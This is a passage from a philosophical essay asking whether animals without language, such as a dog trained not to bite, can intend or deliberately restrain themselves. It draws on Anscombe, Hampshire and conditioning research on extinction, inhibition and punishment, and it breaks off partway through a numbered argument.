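# Intention and Restraint in Creatures Without Language

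## What the question asks

Some dogs learn through training not to bite when a stranger handles them, and some people decide not to hit someone who insults them. From a distance the two look much alike, because each is provoked and doesn't attack. But the dog has no language, so nobody can ask it what it was about to do or why it didn't do it. The question is whether the dog held back in the same sense as the person. The answer depends on what it means to intend something and to hold back, and on whether a creature without words can do either.

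Philosophers of action study the difference between doing something and merely undergoing or causing it. A fire burns a log, ants build a nest, and a woman knits a sweater. The ants act in a sense that the fire does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes a tradition, going back to Plato and Aristotle, that also distinguishes the knitter from the ants because she acts intentionally, out of her capacity to reason.

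The word "intention" covers more than one thing even when it is applied only to people. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a short book to which much of the later literature goes back, distinguishes three: the intention someone expresses by announcing what she is going to do, the intentional character of something she does, and the further aim she has in doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) illustrates all three with its own author, who intends to finish the entry by the end of the month, is typing intentionally, and is typing in order to write an opening sentence. Considering only one of these leads to mistakes about the others. Someone who thought only of plans, for example, might conclude that intention always concerns the future, and would then be unable to account for a man who waves to a friend on the spur of the moment.

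### Inclination, intention and restraint

A creature can show restraint only if it has something to restrain. The weakest such thing is an inclination, which is a present tendency to do something, whether or not the creature acts on it. A man walking past a bakery smells bread and feels like going in. He did not choose to feel that way, and he may well walk on. Even a strong inclination is not an intention. Someone can want clean teeth, know that only a dentist will clean them, and do nothing about going for months. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Michael Bratman, a philosopher who works on planning, he has no intention to go because he has not settled on going.

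Intention in acting is the aim a creature has in doing what it is now doing. A woman may be painting a window frame, for example, to keep the damp out. One activity can have several aims, each serving the next. Anscombe imagined a man who moves his arm to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water supply, and fills the supply to poison the people inside. Some of what we do has no aim. Steward (2022), in *Animal Agency*, counts absent-minded scratching and fiddling with one's jewellery as actions, although we need not intend them.

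Intention for the future is being settled on doing something later, possibly without having begun. For example, a reviewer may intend to write a book review before she has opened the book. Such cases changed Donald Davidson's mind. His early theory treated talk of the intention with which someone acts as a way of redescribing what she is doing in light of what she wants and believes, but a reviewer who has not started is not yet doing anything to redescribe. Other philosophers, including Michael Thompson, reply that anyone who intends to do something is already under way with it, however faintly. The dispute matters for animals because a reviewer who has not started can tell her editor that she intends to write the review, whereas a dog in that condition, if a dog can be in it, would give an onlooker very little evidence of its intention.

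Inhibition is any process that stops or weakens a response that would otherwise occur. A walker about to step off the kerb freezes at the sound of a horn before she has had time to think. A man whose parents scolded him for putting his elbows on the table still keeps them off it at sixty, without thinking about it. This is trained inhibition, which means not responding because earlier training weakened or blocked the response, without weighing the matter now. People have many trained inhibitions, so the distinction between trained and decided restraint does not exactly match the distinction between dogs and people.

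Deliberate restraint is holding back, for a reason one has at the time, from something one is aware of being inclined to do. A dinner guest wants the last slice of pie, notices that the host has not had any, and leaves it on the plate. If she had never wanted the slice, leaving it would have taken no restraint. It is also not enough that she resolved earlier to leave the slice and that it is still there at the end of the evening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention points out that someone who intends to skip breakfast, but skips it only because he forgot about it, has not skipped it intentionally.

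### Three questions

Can a creature without words intend anything? Can it hold back an inclination? Can it hold back something it intends? These questions are easy to confuse, but a person could give them different answers without contradiction.

Asking whether a creature without language can intend is narrower than asking whether it can act. Steward retells Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider that walks across the ground, after which a child ties strings to its legs and makes them move in exactly the same way. Only the walking is the spider's own doing, and one can see that without deciding whether spiders have intentions. A bird in its first breeding season picks out moss and grass and weaves them into a very good nest. But if it has no idea that the nest will hold eggs and chicks, Steward notes, one may wonder whether it really intends to build a nest, however purposeful the building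 looks. Some philosophers go further and hold that beliefs, desires and intentions all require a language. This view, called lingualism, rules out intention in every creature without language, whatever its species.

A creature might hold back an inclination even if lingualism were true, since this takes only a tendency and some process that checks it. Deliberate restraint also requires intention. The guest leaves the pie for a reason, so she leaves it intentionally. Had she said "I am not going to take it", she would have expressed an intention, just as she would have by saying that she was going to take it. Anscombe discusses the negative form in a separate section at the end of her book. It seems to follow that a dog that deliberately restrained itself from taking meat would intend to leave the meat alone. Someone who denies that dogs have intentions must therefore attribute all of their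 holding back to a simpler kind of inhibition.

The idea of holding back something one intends is strange even when applied to people. Suppose a woman at the kerb intends to cross when the light turns green. McDowell (2011), discussing this example in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, holds that she has a single intention that changes its shape. It is an intention for the future while the light is red and becomes an intention in acting when the light changes, provided that she notices the change, has not forgotten, meets no obstacle and does not change her mind. Now suppose that the light turns green and she decides not to cross. Once she decides this, she no longer intends to cross, so she has no intention to hold back. She may still feel drawn to the other side of the street, but she would then be resisting an inclination rather than an intention.

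The angry man probably has even less to give up. He feels like hitting someone but decides not to before he has settled on anything, so he never had an intention to drop. If he changes his mind in mid-swing, he no longer intends to hit, but he still has to stop the movement of his arm, which may be hard.

Some cases come closer. McDowell observes that a person baking a cake has one intention that runs through many steps, such as beating the eggs and then folding in the flour, until the cake is done. Suppose she means to open the oven after twenty minutes but, with her hand on the door, remembers that a draught can sink a sponge, so she waits. She still intends to bake the cake, and she has held back from a step she intended as part of baking it. But it would be more exact to say that she gave up her intention to open the oven then and kept her intention to bake the cake. Consider again the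 woman at the kerb, while the light is still red. She feels like dashing across but waits. Her restraint is compatible with her intention, because she holds back an inclination to go now and intends to go later.

The best candidate may be a diver at the end of a high board who is fully resolved to jump but whose legs will not move. He still intends to jump, and fear is stopping him against his will, so he would hardly describe himself as showing restraint.

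Anyone who claims that an animal suppressed an intention needs to explain what there was to suppress, because an inclination it did not act on, or a step it put off, would usually account for the same behaviour.

### Two senses, or one sense and two ways of checking

Suppose one person says that the dog at the back door intends to get into the garden, and another says that dogs do not intend anything. They may disagree about the dog, or they may only mean different things by "intend".

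*A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* uses the stock example of a word with two senses, "bank". If I say that there is a bank at the end of the road, meaning the edge of a river, and you say that there is none, meaning somewhere to pay in a cheque, we can both be right, so going to look won't show that one of us is mistaken.

The sentence "Maria is at home" has one sense, and there are several ways to find out whether it is true. A caller can ring the bell or look for her car in the drive. If nobody answers but the car is there, the two checks conflict and one of them is misleading, because both were checks on the same fact. This suggests a rough test for words: a word probably has one sense if two findings about "the same thing" can conflict, and two if they cannot.

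We can find out what a person intends by asking her or by watching her. Melamed (2020), in *Anscombe and the Unity of Intention*, distinguishes an agent who expresses her own intention in saying what she is doing from an observer who reports it from what he sees. The two can conflict, and on Melamed's reading of Anscombe the observer's report must ultimately be judged against what the agent herself would profess. With a dog, we can only watch. One view is that "intends" means the same thing when said of the dog and of its owner, and we just have one less way to find out what the dog intends. Another is that being able to say what one is doing, and why, is part of intending, so whatever we find out by watching the dog is something different that we also call intention.

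Anscombe thought it implausible that "intention" changes its meaning between her three headings, as "bank" can between uses. In the opening section of her book, which Holton quotes in the lecture notes *Anscombe I*, she takes our temptation to speak of different senses as a sign that we are "pretty much in the dark" about the concept. Melamed calls the position Anscombe rejects the homonymy thesis and the one Anscombe accepts the single account thesis. But her headings divide up uses of the word for one and the same person, so a reader could accept her view and still ask whether the word keeps its meaning when we apply it to dogs. Anscombe did allow, in a passage that *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* (2020) quotes, that animals can have intentions while lacking any distinct expression of them.

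Related words cause the same trouble. Steward suspects that people who argue over whether animals are rational often use the word differently, some to mean a set of abilities that comes in degrees and others to mean a whole form of life that is open to reasons as such. In *Making Sense of Animals*, Hurley finds an equivocation between a thinner and a richer sense of "having reasons".

One also cannot settle how to check for intention before deciding what intention means. Criminal courts have to establish what a defendant intended, and the defendant can talk but may be lying. *Intention, Action and States of Mind*, a chapter on the philosophy of criminal law, argues that any answer to how intention can be proved presupposes some view of what mental states are and how they relate to conduct.

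The answer determines what observation could establish about the goals of creatures and systems that cannot speak. If only the method differs, whether a rat has a goal is a factual matter that good enough experiments could settle. In this spirit, Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, recommends that cognitive scientists treat philosophical theories as starting points for empirical work, and so sidestep the arguments over whether it is appropriate to credit animals or computers with such states. If the sense differs, the same experiments would show that the rat has something, perhaps very interesting, but would leave open whether it has goals in the way the experimenter does.

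The answer can also be made too easy. On Daniel Dennett's view, as Steward presents it, whether a system has beliefs and desires depends on how well we can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing them, and he is willing to treat chess computers and thermostats this way. He saw that a lectern could be treated this way too. If we credit the lectern with a desire to stay exactly where it is, it will behave as predicted, but we already knew that it would do nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, asks for more than successful prediction. An animal looks for food in many different ways and in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those episodes. In all of them, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A simple thermostat closes its switch because a strip of metal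 bends as the room cools, and that explanation covers every occasion.

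## A dog trained not to bite

Suppose a terrier used to snap at visitors who took hold of its collar. Its owners hired a trainer, who came every day for a month and swatted the dog with a rolled-up newspaper whenever it snapped. Now it stands still when visitors take its collar. The training could have changed the dog in several ways, and only some of them would leave it with an urge to snap that it could hold back.

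### Four explanations

The terrier may simply have lost the inclination to bite. A hand on the collar used to make it want to snap and no longer does, just as someone who hated olives as a child may not mind them at thirty.

The dog may instead still be inclined to bite, but fear or a learned signal suppresses the inclination. This would be trained inhibition. For example, the trainer may have hit the dog with a newspaper so often that the sight of him frightens it, and it freezes.

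Or the terrier may still want to snap but hold back because it expects a snap to bring the newspaper, which it dislikes more than the hand. This explanation assumes the dog knows what its act leads to. Experimenters have ways of testing for such knowledge, mostly in rats and pigeons.

The most generous explanation is that the terrier has a lasting aim of its own, such as staying on good terms with the people it lives with, and refrains from biting because that would work against this aim. Training may have given the dog the aim, as parents may give a child the aim of being honest, but the dog would now keep to it even when nobody was there to punish a bite.

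These explanations lead us to expect different things when the circumstances change.

| Explanation | The trainer leaves | The place changes | Punishment ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The inclination is gone | No biting | No biting | No biting |
| Fear or a signal suppresses it | Biting returns if the trainer was the signal | Biting returns if the old place was the signal | Biting returns gradually, as the fear fades |
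| The dog expects a bad result | Biting returns if the dog expects nobody else to punish it | Biting returns only if the dog expects a different result there | Biting returns once the dog finds out |
| The dog has an aim of its own | No biting | No biting | No biting, for as long as the dog keeps the aim |

A dog with no inclination to bite and a dog with a settled aim of not biting would behave alike in all three situations, but the dog with the aim should still show signs of the inclination. It might stiffen or growl, or leave the room when a toddler comes toward it with both hands out. Such signs need careful interpretation because, as the psychologist Thomas Zentall points out, a growl may indicate anger or fear, or may be an unemotional defence of territory.

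Fear and expectation are also hard to separate. Suppose the trainer stops coming, and one day the terrier snaps at a plumber and nothing happens. If it had held back because it expected the newspaper, it now has evidence that it was wrong, whereas a fear would normally take many harmless visits to fade. But the difference is only one of degree, and some dogs change slowly in any case. *A History of Dogs as Subjects in North American Experimental Psychological Research* (Feuerbacher and Wynne, 2011) describes how William T. James, who compared breeds, taught dogs to lift a paw at a signal that a shock was coming. After he stopped giving shocks, one excitable dog lifted its paw at the signal 600 times and still had not quit.

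Running these tests on biting with real visitors would be reckless, but experimenters have studied what dogs do about forbidden food when nobody is watching. Call and colleagues (2003), in *Domestic dogs (Canis familiaris) are sensitive to the attentional state of humans*, forbade twelve dogs to take a visible piece of food. In some trials the experimenter kept looking at the dog. In others she left the room, turned her back, did something else or closed her eyes. The dogs took less food when she was looking. So they were still inclined to eat the food, and they do not seem to have had a settled aim of leaving it alone. The result is compatible with both of the other explanations. A watching face may have become a signal that suppresses eating, or the dogs may have expected the experimenter to respond only if she was looking.

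A person can become a signal for a dog. W. Horsley Gantt, an American who had worked in Ivan Pavlov's laboratory, and his colleagues found that a dog's heart sped up when someone walked into the room and slowed when that person petted it. According to Feuerbacher and Wynne, later researchers in the same tradition gave dogs different experiences with people. The dogs' hearts sped up most when someone they associated with shock entered, and least when someone they associated with petting did.

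### What extinction leaves behind

A dog might lose an inclination through what psychologists call extinction. In the standard laboratory procedure, an experimenter repeatedly sounds a tone and then gives a dog meat, until the dog salivates at the tone. She then keeps sounding the tone but gives no meat, and the dog salivates less and less, and may stop altogether. Extinction also works on acts. If the terrier snapped because snapping made visitors let go, and visitors then wore thick gloves and kept hold, the terrier should gradually snap less without being punished.

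A rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 gives one account of what happens in the dog. Each signal has a value, V, which stands for how strongly the dog expects the meat when it meets that signal. After each trial, the value of every signal that was present changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the value the meat can support, or zero if no meat comes, and ΣV is the total value of all the signals present. The bracket is the difference between what came and what the dog expected. The speed of learning is set by α, which depends on the signal, and β, which depends on the meat. If the dog fully expects meat and gets it, the bracket is zero and the dog learns nothing.

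Let the meat be worth 100, let αβ be 0.2, and suppose training has already brought the tone's value to 100. The experimenter now sounds the tone and gives no meat. The difference is −100, a fifth of that is −20, and the tone's value falls to 80. On the next trial it falls to 64, then to 51.2, and so on toward zero. At zero the tone has the same value as one the dog has never heard, so on this account extinction erases what the dog learned in training.

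*The computational nature of memory modification* reports that most researchers now think this is wrong, because extinguished responses come back. Sometimes they return after a delay alone, which is called spontaneous recovery. Giving the animal the shock (or the food) again without the tone can also revive its response to the tone, which is called reinstatement.

Renewal is the most telling kind of return, and *Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning* describes the usual design. An animal first hears a tone followed by shock in one place, A, and learns to fear the tone. It then hears the tone without shock in another place, B, until the fear fades (extinction). When the animal hears the tone back in A, the fear reappears. Fear of A itself cannot fully explain this, because the fear also returns in a third place, C, where the animal has never had a shock, and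 when training and extinction both happen in A and only the test happens elsewhere. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* notes that experimenters have found renewal in humans, rodents and pigeons, and with food as well as unpleasant events.

Mark Bouton, a psychologist who has done much of the work on renewal, interprets extinction as forming a second memory. The animal keeps the memory that shock follows the tone and adds a memory that nothing follows it, and the two compete when it hears the tone again. The second memory is most likely to prevail in the place where the animal formed it. If the terrier learned to stand still in this way in the kitchen, its owners have reason to be careful in the park, where it may still bite.

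Renewal suggests that extinction suppresses fear, because the fear returns in another box without any more shocks. If extinction had erased the link between tone and shock, the animal would have to learn it again. At least part of the link therefore survived, but if the fear returns at only half strength, extinction may have erased the rest.

The inference also works in only one direction, because a response may fail to return even though the animal has forgotten nothing. *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories* describes mice that had learned to fear a sound a month earlier. One group spent five minutes in an open arena and two hours later had a reminder of the sound followed by extinction. Their fear showed no spontaneous recovery, renewal or reinstatement. The paper presents this as evidence that the extinction memory had persisted,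 which leaves open whether the old fear also remained. What remains may also appear in a response the experimenter isn't measuring. Gantt found that a dog could lose one response to a signal and keep another, so a dog might stop lifting its paw while its heart still raced.

Some researchers would rather revise the rule than abandon it. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* proposes that the place where extinction happened acquires a negative value, which fades with time. Spontaneous recovery would then occur because an inhibition wears off, and there should be less recovery in a different place, a prediction that, to the paper's authors' knowledge, nobody had tested. However, a single process may not be enough. *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility* cites evidence that damage to the brain's hippocampus can abolish renewal but not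 reinstatement, while damage to the fornix, a bundle of nerve fibres, can do the reverse.

### A signal with a negative value

A dog that expects meat after a tone can show how something could acquire a negative value. On some trials the experimenter sounds the tone alone and gives meat. On others, mixed in with these, she switches on a light along with the tone and gives no meat. The dog comes to salivate at the tone alone but not at the tone with the light. The light has become a conditioned inhibitor, a signal that has come to predict the absence of an expected event and so suppresses the response to that event.

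With the same numbers as before, the first five trials go like this.

| Trial | Signals | Meat | Value expected | Change in each signal present | Tone afterwards | Light afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Tone and light | No | 100 | −20 | 80 | −20 |
| 2 | Tone | Yes | 80 | +4 | 84 | −20 |
| 3 | Tone and light | No | 64 | −12.8 | 71.2 | −32.8 |
| 4 | Tone | Yes | 71.2 | +5.8 | 77.0 | −32.8 |
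| 5 | Tone and light | No | 44.2 | −8.8 | 68.1 | −41.6 |

On the first trial the dog expects 100 and gets nothing, so both signals lose 20, which takes the light from zero to −20. On the second trial the tone regains a little, while the light is absent and stays at −20. If the trials go on long enough, the tone climbs back to 100 and the light falls to −100, so the two sum to zero. If the light had come on by itself when the dog expected nothing, it would have stayed at zero. Under this rule, inhibition can develop only against an existing expectation.

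A dog that does not salivate at a light may have learned that the light means no meat, or it may have learned nothing about the light. As with the terrier, we see only that nothing happens. *Safety Learning in Anxiety, Pavlovian Conditioned Inhibition and COVID Concerns* describes two tests that experimenters use to tell these cases apart. In the summation test, they present the light together with a separately learned signal for meat, such as a buzzer. If the dog has learned that the light means no meat, the light should reduce its response to the buzzer too. With the numbers above, a buzzer worth 100 and a light worth −41.6 add up to 58.4.

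In the retardation test, experimenters start giving meat after the light and watch how quickly the animal learns to expect it. The light has further to climb than a neutral signal. It would stand at −13.3 after one pairing and 9.4 after two, while a new light with the same learning rate would reach 36 after two.

*When is the Rat Retrosplenial Cortex Required for Stimulus Integration?* shows how this is done in practice. For the summation test, the experimenters gave the rats a separately trained signal four times alone and four times with the presumed inhibitor, two minutes apart. After six more sessions of the original training, they compared how quickly the rats learned about the inhibitor and about a nearly unfamiliar light. They had shown the rats the light only four times before, so that the rats would not learn to ignore it.

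Both tests are used because a signal can pass either one without being an inhibitor. In the summation test, a light might reduce the response to a buzzer just because the animal turns to look at the light. But an animal that pays a lot of attention to a light should learn about it quickly, so a light that only distracts should fail the retardation test. *The effect of US signalling and the US–CS interval on backward conditioning* reports that one signal passed the summation test in mice, but the mice then learned to expect food after it faster than after the control signal. The paper suggests that they may just have been orienting toward it. The training also doesn't always produce an inhibitor. In *Strain comparisons in inhibitory discrimination learning and novel object recognition procedures*, two strains of rat showed no sign of inhibition on the summation test.

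The terrier's owner may be a signal like this. Perhaps strangers have often hurt the dog by tugging its collar, but never when its owner was in the room. It might then stand still beside its owner because it does not expect to be hurt, rather than out of fear. Feuerbacher and Wynne describe work in which dogs had a smaller rise in heart rate and moved their paws less when a person petted them during a warning signal and the shock that followed. But petting may be calming in itself, so this is not clearly conditioned inhibition.

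### From signals to bites

The Rescorla–Wagner rule covers learning about signals and has no term for the dog's behaviour. Under the rule, a tone paired with meat gains value whether the dog sits, barks or scratches itself. To apply the rule to biting, one has to make the outcome depend on the bite and add a step from what the dog expects to what it does.

*The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior* (Church, 1963) defines punishment as an unpleasant event that the animal's response produces. The review indicates that a shock suppresses the response more when it comes only if the animal responds than when it comes regardless of what the animal does.

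In *Punishment*, Solomon (1964) describes the basic experiment. A hungry rat learns to run down an alley to a box with food in it. The experimenter then removes the food and electrifies the alley and the box, and the rat soon stops running and stays where it started. It has learned not to run down the alley without being taught anything in particular to do instead.

One way to extend the rule is to treat the animal's own movement as a signal, an idea Solomon takes from two other psychologists, Mowrer and Dinsmoor. A rat that presses a lever sees the lever, touches it and feels its own leg move. If a shock follows, these sensations can all come to frighten the rat, and it will stop pressing because stopping brings relief. For the terrier, the signal might be the feeling of its own lips drawing back. The rule can assign a value to that feeling, just as it can to a tone.

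Solomon suspected that fear alone would not suppress an act for long. A rat that gets a very brief shock lets go of the lever by reflex within a fifth of a second, and the shock ends before the rat does anything else. Once the shocks stop, its fear fades and it should soon press again. He proposed, but had not yet tried, keeping the shock on until the rat huddled in a corner. Then both the fear and the habit of huddling would have to fade before the rat pressed again.

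Alternatively, one could attach an expectation to the act itself, so that the terrier expects snapping to result in the newspaper. This assumes that the terrier holds back because of what it expects to follow, whereas treating the feeling of its lips as a signal assumes that it holds back out of fear. The arithmetic can't be used to decide which assumption is right.

Solomon reports that the effect of shock depends on its strength. As it increases from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes, an animal at first merely notices it, then stops what it was doing but later recovers completely, then recovers only in part, and at the top of the range stops with no observable recovery. Two other findings look like suppression. B. F. Skinner punished rats mildly, with a slap on the paw from the lever. They pressed more slowly for a while, but by the time they gave up pressing altogether they had pressed as many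 times as rats usually do. In other experiments, rats that had completely stopped running down an alley because of shock ran again in a similar one.

The effect of mild punishment lasts much longer if the animal has another way to get what it wants. Whiting and Mowrer rewarded rats for taking one route to food, then punished them for taking it, and then provided another. The rats never took the old route again. They may have lost the inclination to take it, or they may just have had no further use for it. House-training is a clearer case. A dog that doesn't urinate in the house but does as soon as someone lets it out obviously hasn't lost the inclination to urinate.

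The psychologist Edward Thorndike thought that punishment worked by letting the animal know what would happen, frightening it, or getting it to do something else, rather than by weakening the habit directly. Solomon answers that Thorndike had no way to tell, because a rat that stops pressing a lever looks the same whether its habit of pressing has weakened or a new habit of sitting still has displaced it.

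### How puppies learn to bite gently

Puppies often bite one another in play, and many grow into dogs that can hold a person's hand in their mouths without hurting it. The usual explanation is that when a puppy bites too hard, its littermate yelps and stops playing, so the biter learns to bite more softly. This would be punishment by loss of play, but there is little controlled evidence for this explanation. A gentle bite is interesting because the puppy has softened its bite without giving up biting.

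Puppies have the chance to learn this way. According to *A Descriptive Methodology for Studying the Ontogeny of Object Play*, they mouth and wrestle with littermates before they play alone. Serious fights seem to be less common. In *Resource management practices of Canadian and American domestic dog breeders*, only 27 of 293 breeders reported aggression between littermates around the food bowl.

*Investigating the Function of Play Bows in Dog and Wolf Puppies* tested the idea that a puppy bows to show that its bites are not an attack. If so, the puppy that bows should be the rougher of the two just before or just after the bow. It was not, and in dogs the other puppy was rougher after the bow. In *Friendship or Competition?*, wins and losses in play were about even in both German Shepherd litters at seven weeks, and in one of them at nine. The stronger puppies may have held back, but littermates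 may also just be about equally strong, and according to the paper, the sample is too small for firm conclusions.

Two other findings don't fit the usual explanation very well. In *Comparing the tractability of young hand-raised wolves (Canis lupus) and dogs*, hand-raised dogs were less likely than wolves to try to bite during testing at twelve weeks, but by sixteen weeks the dogs tried more often than they had before. If puppies were steadily learning to moderate their bite, one might expect fewer attempts with age, although the number of attempts doesn't show how hard they bit. Pierantoni, Albertini and Pirrone (2011), in *Prevalence of owner-reported behaviours in dogs separated from the litter*, compared 70 adult dogs that had left their litters at 30 to 40 days with 70 that had left at two months. If littermates teach gentle biting, the dogs that left early should bite more. Their owners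 reported more barking, destructiveness and possessiveness over food and toys, among other differences, but not more biting. This is weak evidence either way, because it relies on owners' answers to a questionnaire and the puppies were not assigned to leave early or late.

None of these studies ran a proper test, which would measure how hard puppies bite from week to week and compare those whose partners stop playing after a hard bite with those whose partners carry on.

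### Suppression without restraint

If biting returned when the trainer left, we would have reason to think that something had been suppressing it, but it wouldn't follow that the dog had been restraining itself. A dog that has learned that a long tone ends in food salivates little when the tone begins and more as the end approaches. Pavlov called this inhibition of delay. *Do long delay conditioned stimuli develop inhibitory properties?* explains that something unfamiliar, such as a new sound, can bring out the response at once. So something had been suppressing the saliva, but we wouldn't say that the dog had been trying not to salivate.

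The same is true of people. Exposure therapy for a fear of spiders relies on extinction, and the fear can come back in a new place. Suppose a man's fear returns on holiday. It had presumably been suppressed in the weeks before, when he could sit calmly beside a spider. But he wasn't holding himself back from running out of the room, because he didn't feel like running. On Bouton's account, the memory that spiders are harmless kept the fear from arising. The terrier could likewise have no inclination to bite as it stands in the kitchen with a hand on its collar, even if it could become a biter again.

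The terrier restrains itself deliberately only if it is inclined to bite at the time and holds back for a reason of its own. Removing the trainer or changing the room is a poor test because it changes both the signals and the dog's reasons. A better test would keep the signals the same and change how much the dog has to gain or lose.

Solomon describes a similar case from his laboratory, where puppies were swatted with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets. They ate the pellets eagerly, but when they had only horsemeat, they starved to death. A puppy weighing a swat against its hunger would surely have eaten, so fear or a trained inhibition more likely stopped them. Solomon calls these observations preliminary and gives no numbers. Still, a terrier that let a stranger drag it by the collar until it choked, and never snapped, would closely resemble those puppies.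 If it tolerated a tug but snapped when it began to choke, it might have been weighing the choking against the consequences of biting, though the choking could also have simply overpowered its fear.

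## A person who decides not to strike

We have to infer from the terrier's behaviour whether it weighed anything before it kept still, but a person can often tell us. Suppose Paul is at a family lunch when his brother Neil says loudly that Paul only visited their mother when he was short of money. Paul feels his arm tense and realises he is about to hit Neil. Then he sees Neil's daughter watching from across the table. He doesn't want her to see her father get hit, so he puts his hands in his lap and says nothing, though he is still angry when he drives home.

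This is deliberate restraint, and if Paul's wife asks him in the car why he didn't hit Neil, he can tell her that the girl was there. It is less clear whether he needed words to make the decision or only to report it.

### Telling oneself what one will do

Stuart Hampshire (1914–2004), an English philosopher, held that intention depends on being able to say what one is going to do. In his main book on the subject, *Thought and Action* (1959), he opposed a tradition in which, according to a review in The Spectator (1959), people use reason to find the best means to ends they already desire. In that tradition, if Paul wants both to hit Neil and to spare his niece, he acts on the stronger desire. Hampshire thought people also make up their minds, and he put intention at the centre of his account of them. Hacker's (2005) tribute, also titled *Thought and Action*, describes how closely Hampshire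 connected perception and action.

Hampshire argued that it makes no sense to attribute intentions to an animal that cannot reflect on what it is going to do and announce it, to itself or to anyone else. He meant that such an animal has no intentions, not just that it cannot tell us about them.

Part of his reason was a distinction that he and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew in *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958) between two ways of being sure what one will do. Paul's wife has seen him lose his temper at other lunches, so she may be sure he will hit Neil. Paul could be sure in the same way if he noticed his arm tensing and remembered those lunches. He would then be predicting his own behaviour, much as one predicts a sneeze. But if he has decided to hit Neil, he is sure of it without consulting any evidence.

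In *Freedom of Mind*, a lecture given at the University of Kansas, Hampshire (1967) describes how a person moves from uncertainty to intention. If Paul is unsure whether he will hit Neil, thinks it over, and becomes sure, for a reason, that he won't, he has decided not to. No further act of will is needed. If he comes to doubt that reason, he becomes less sure of what he will do, and while he is unsure, he no longer intends to refrain from hitting Neil.

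To be unsure in this way, Paul needs to have in mind the question of whether he is going to hit his brother. A dog that stops at the edge of a stream, backs away and finally jumps has also gone from hesitating to acting, but it may only have felt drawn both ways until one pull became stronger. This suggests why someone might tie intention to language, since people naturally put questions about their own future into words, but it doesn't prove that one needs the words to have the question.

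### Reasons and rationalisations

When Paul says that he held back because his niece was there, he is also, on Hampshire's account, claiming that he would have reconsidered if he had thought she wasn't there. He might still have left Neil alone, but he would have been less sure about it, at least for a while. Hampshire gives the example of a man who says that he would not have gone to the opera last night if Callas had not been singing. The man can know this without running an experiment, because he can remember how he was thinking when he decided to go.

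Paul can also be wrong about why he held back. Suppose he holds back at every lunch, whether or not his niece is there, and Neil is a much bigger man. Paul's wife may reasonably suspect that his niece's presence was not much of the reason. Hampshire accepts that evidence from similar occasions can show that a stated reason is a rationalisation. He gives the extreme case of someone who believes something because a hypnotist suggested it. If you show this person that his stated reason is mistaken, he gives a different one and keeps the belief.

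So a person can give a reason that didn't move him. A claim about what a creature would otherwise have done can also be true even if the creature can't make that claim. The dogs that Call and colleagues tested took more of the forbidden food when the experimenter wasn't watching, so they would have behaved differently if they had thought her eyes were closed. Hampshire discusses a similar case, an expert who can date a work of art on sight but can't say how he does it. We might discover which clues the expert relies on by interfering with what he sees. Hampshire thinks ordinary language lets us say either that the expert has a reason he doesn't know about or that he has no reason at all.

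We could also describe the dogs either way. But once someone tells the expert which clues he has been using, he has to ask himself whether they are any good, a question nobody can put to a dog.

### How a blow becomes a feeling

Hampshire also had a theory of where private feelings come from, which he set out in his inaugural lecture, *Feeling and Expression* (1960). An angry man may hit someone. If he holds back the blow, he still clenches his fist and glares, which are the beginnings of an attack. If he learns to suppress those too, he is left with an inclination to attack that he can feel but nobody else can see. On this view, the private feeling of anger is what remains after this restraint, rather than something that was there first and caused him to hit people.

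*Disposition and Memory* (1962), which Hampshire published in a psychoanalytic journal, applies this to growing up. A small child who is angry with his brother hits him. As the child learns to control himself, he begins to feel anger that doesn't show, and some of his inclinations as an adult may come from episodes he has forgotten. If this is right, Paul's feeling on the drive home is what remains of the attack he didn't make.

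The theory fits anger well, because anger often feels like something about to happen in one's arms and jaw, but it fits other parts of mental life less well. In *The Idea of Perfection*, published in The Yale Review, the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch objected to Hampshire's picture of a person as an object that moves among other objects and continually turns intention into action. Her best-known example is a woman who thinks her son's wife is common and noisy but always behaves perfectly toward her. Over time the woman looks again, tries to be fair, and comes to see her daughter-in-law as fresh and spontaneous. She has done something that nobody could have seen, and it did not consist of holding back an action.

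Paul could do this as well. On the way home he might remember that Neil nursed their mother for two years and has barely slept since she died. If he then stops being angry, he no longer has anything to restrain. Midgley's complaint in *The Objection to Systematic Humbug* is broader, and she lists *Thought and Action* among the works that argue that inner feeling more or less doesn't exist. That seems unfair to Hampshire, who in his later lectures was trying to explain how people come to have inner feelings.

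This theory doesn't seem to make language necessary for feelings. If the terrier stiffens when a visitor takes its collar but doesn't snap, it too keeps the inclination to bite without acting on it, so it seems to have some private anger. Hampshire could reply that training stopped the terrier's bite, whereas a child learns to control himself. But then the difference between the child and the dog is self-control, and we would still need to know whether self-control requires language.

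Paul can also question his inclination. In *Freedom of Mind*, Hampshire considers someone who learns what caused one of his beliefs but does not yet know whether that cause bears on whether the belief is true. Until he works this out, he no longer believes it, but is only inclined to. Hampshire imagines an advertiser testing which techniques convince people that they have some physical weakness and need a tonic. The advertiser must not tell his subjects what he is doing, because once they knew, they could only report what they felt inclined to believe.

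Hampshire was mainly concerned with belief, but he says at the start of the lecture that he also has people's aims and sentiments in mind. If Paul remembers that he has slept for three hours and drunk four glasses of wine, his thought that Neil deserves a punch may become only an inclination to think so. Paul's arm may be as tense as before, but he no longer takes the tension as a sign that he ought to hit someone. In *Intention, Intellect, and Imagination*, McIntyre finds a similar idea in Hampshire's reading of Spinoza, the seventeenth-century philosopher. Someone who sees the sun rise and set first forms an impression from his senses, then corrects it as he learns more. On this reading, the more people correct their impressions in this way, the freer they are.

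### An argument that restraint needs language

Hampshire did not set out his view as a proof, but one can build an argument from it about restraint.

1. To restrain itself deliberately, a creature must hold back, for a reason it has at the time, from something it is aware of being inclined to do.
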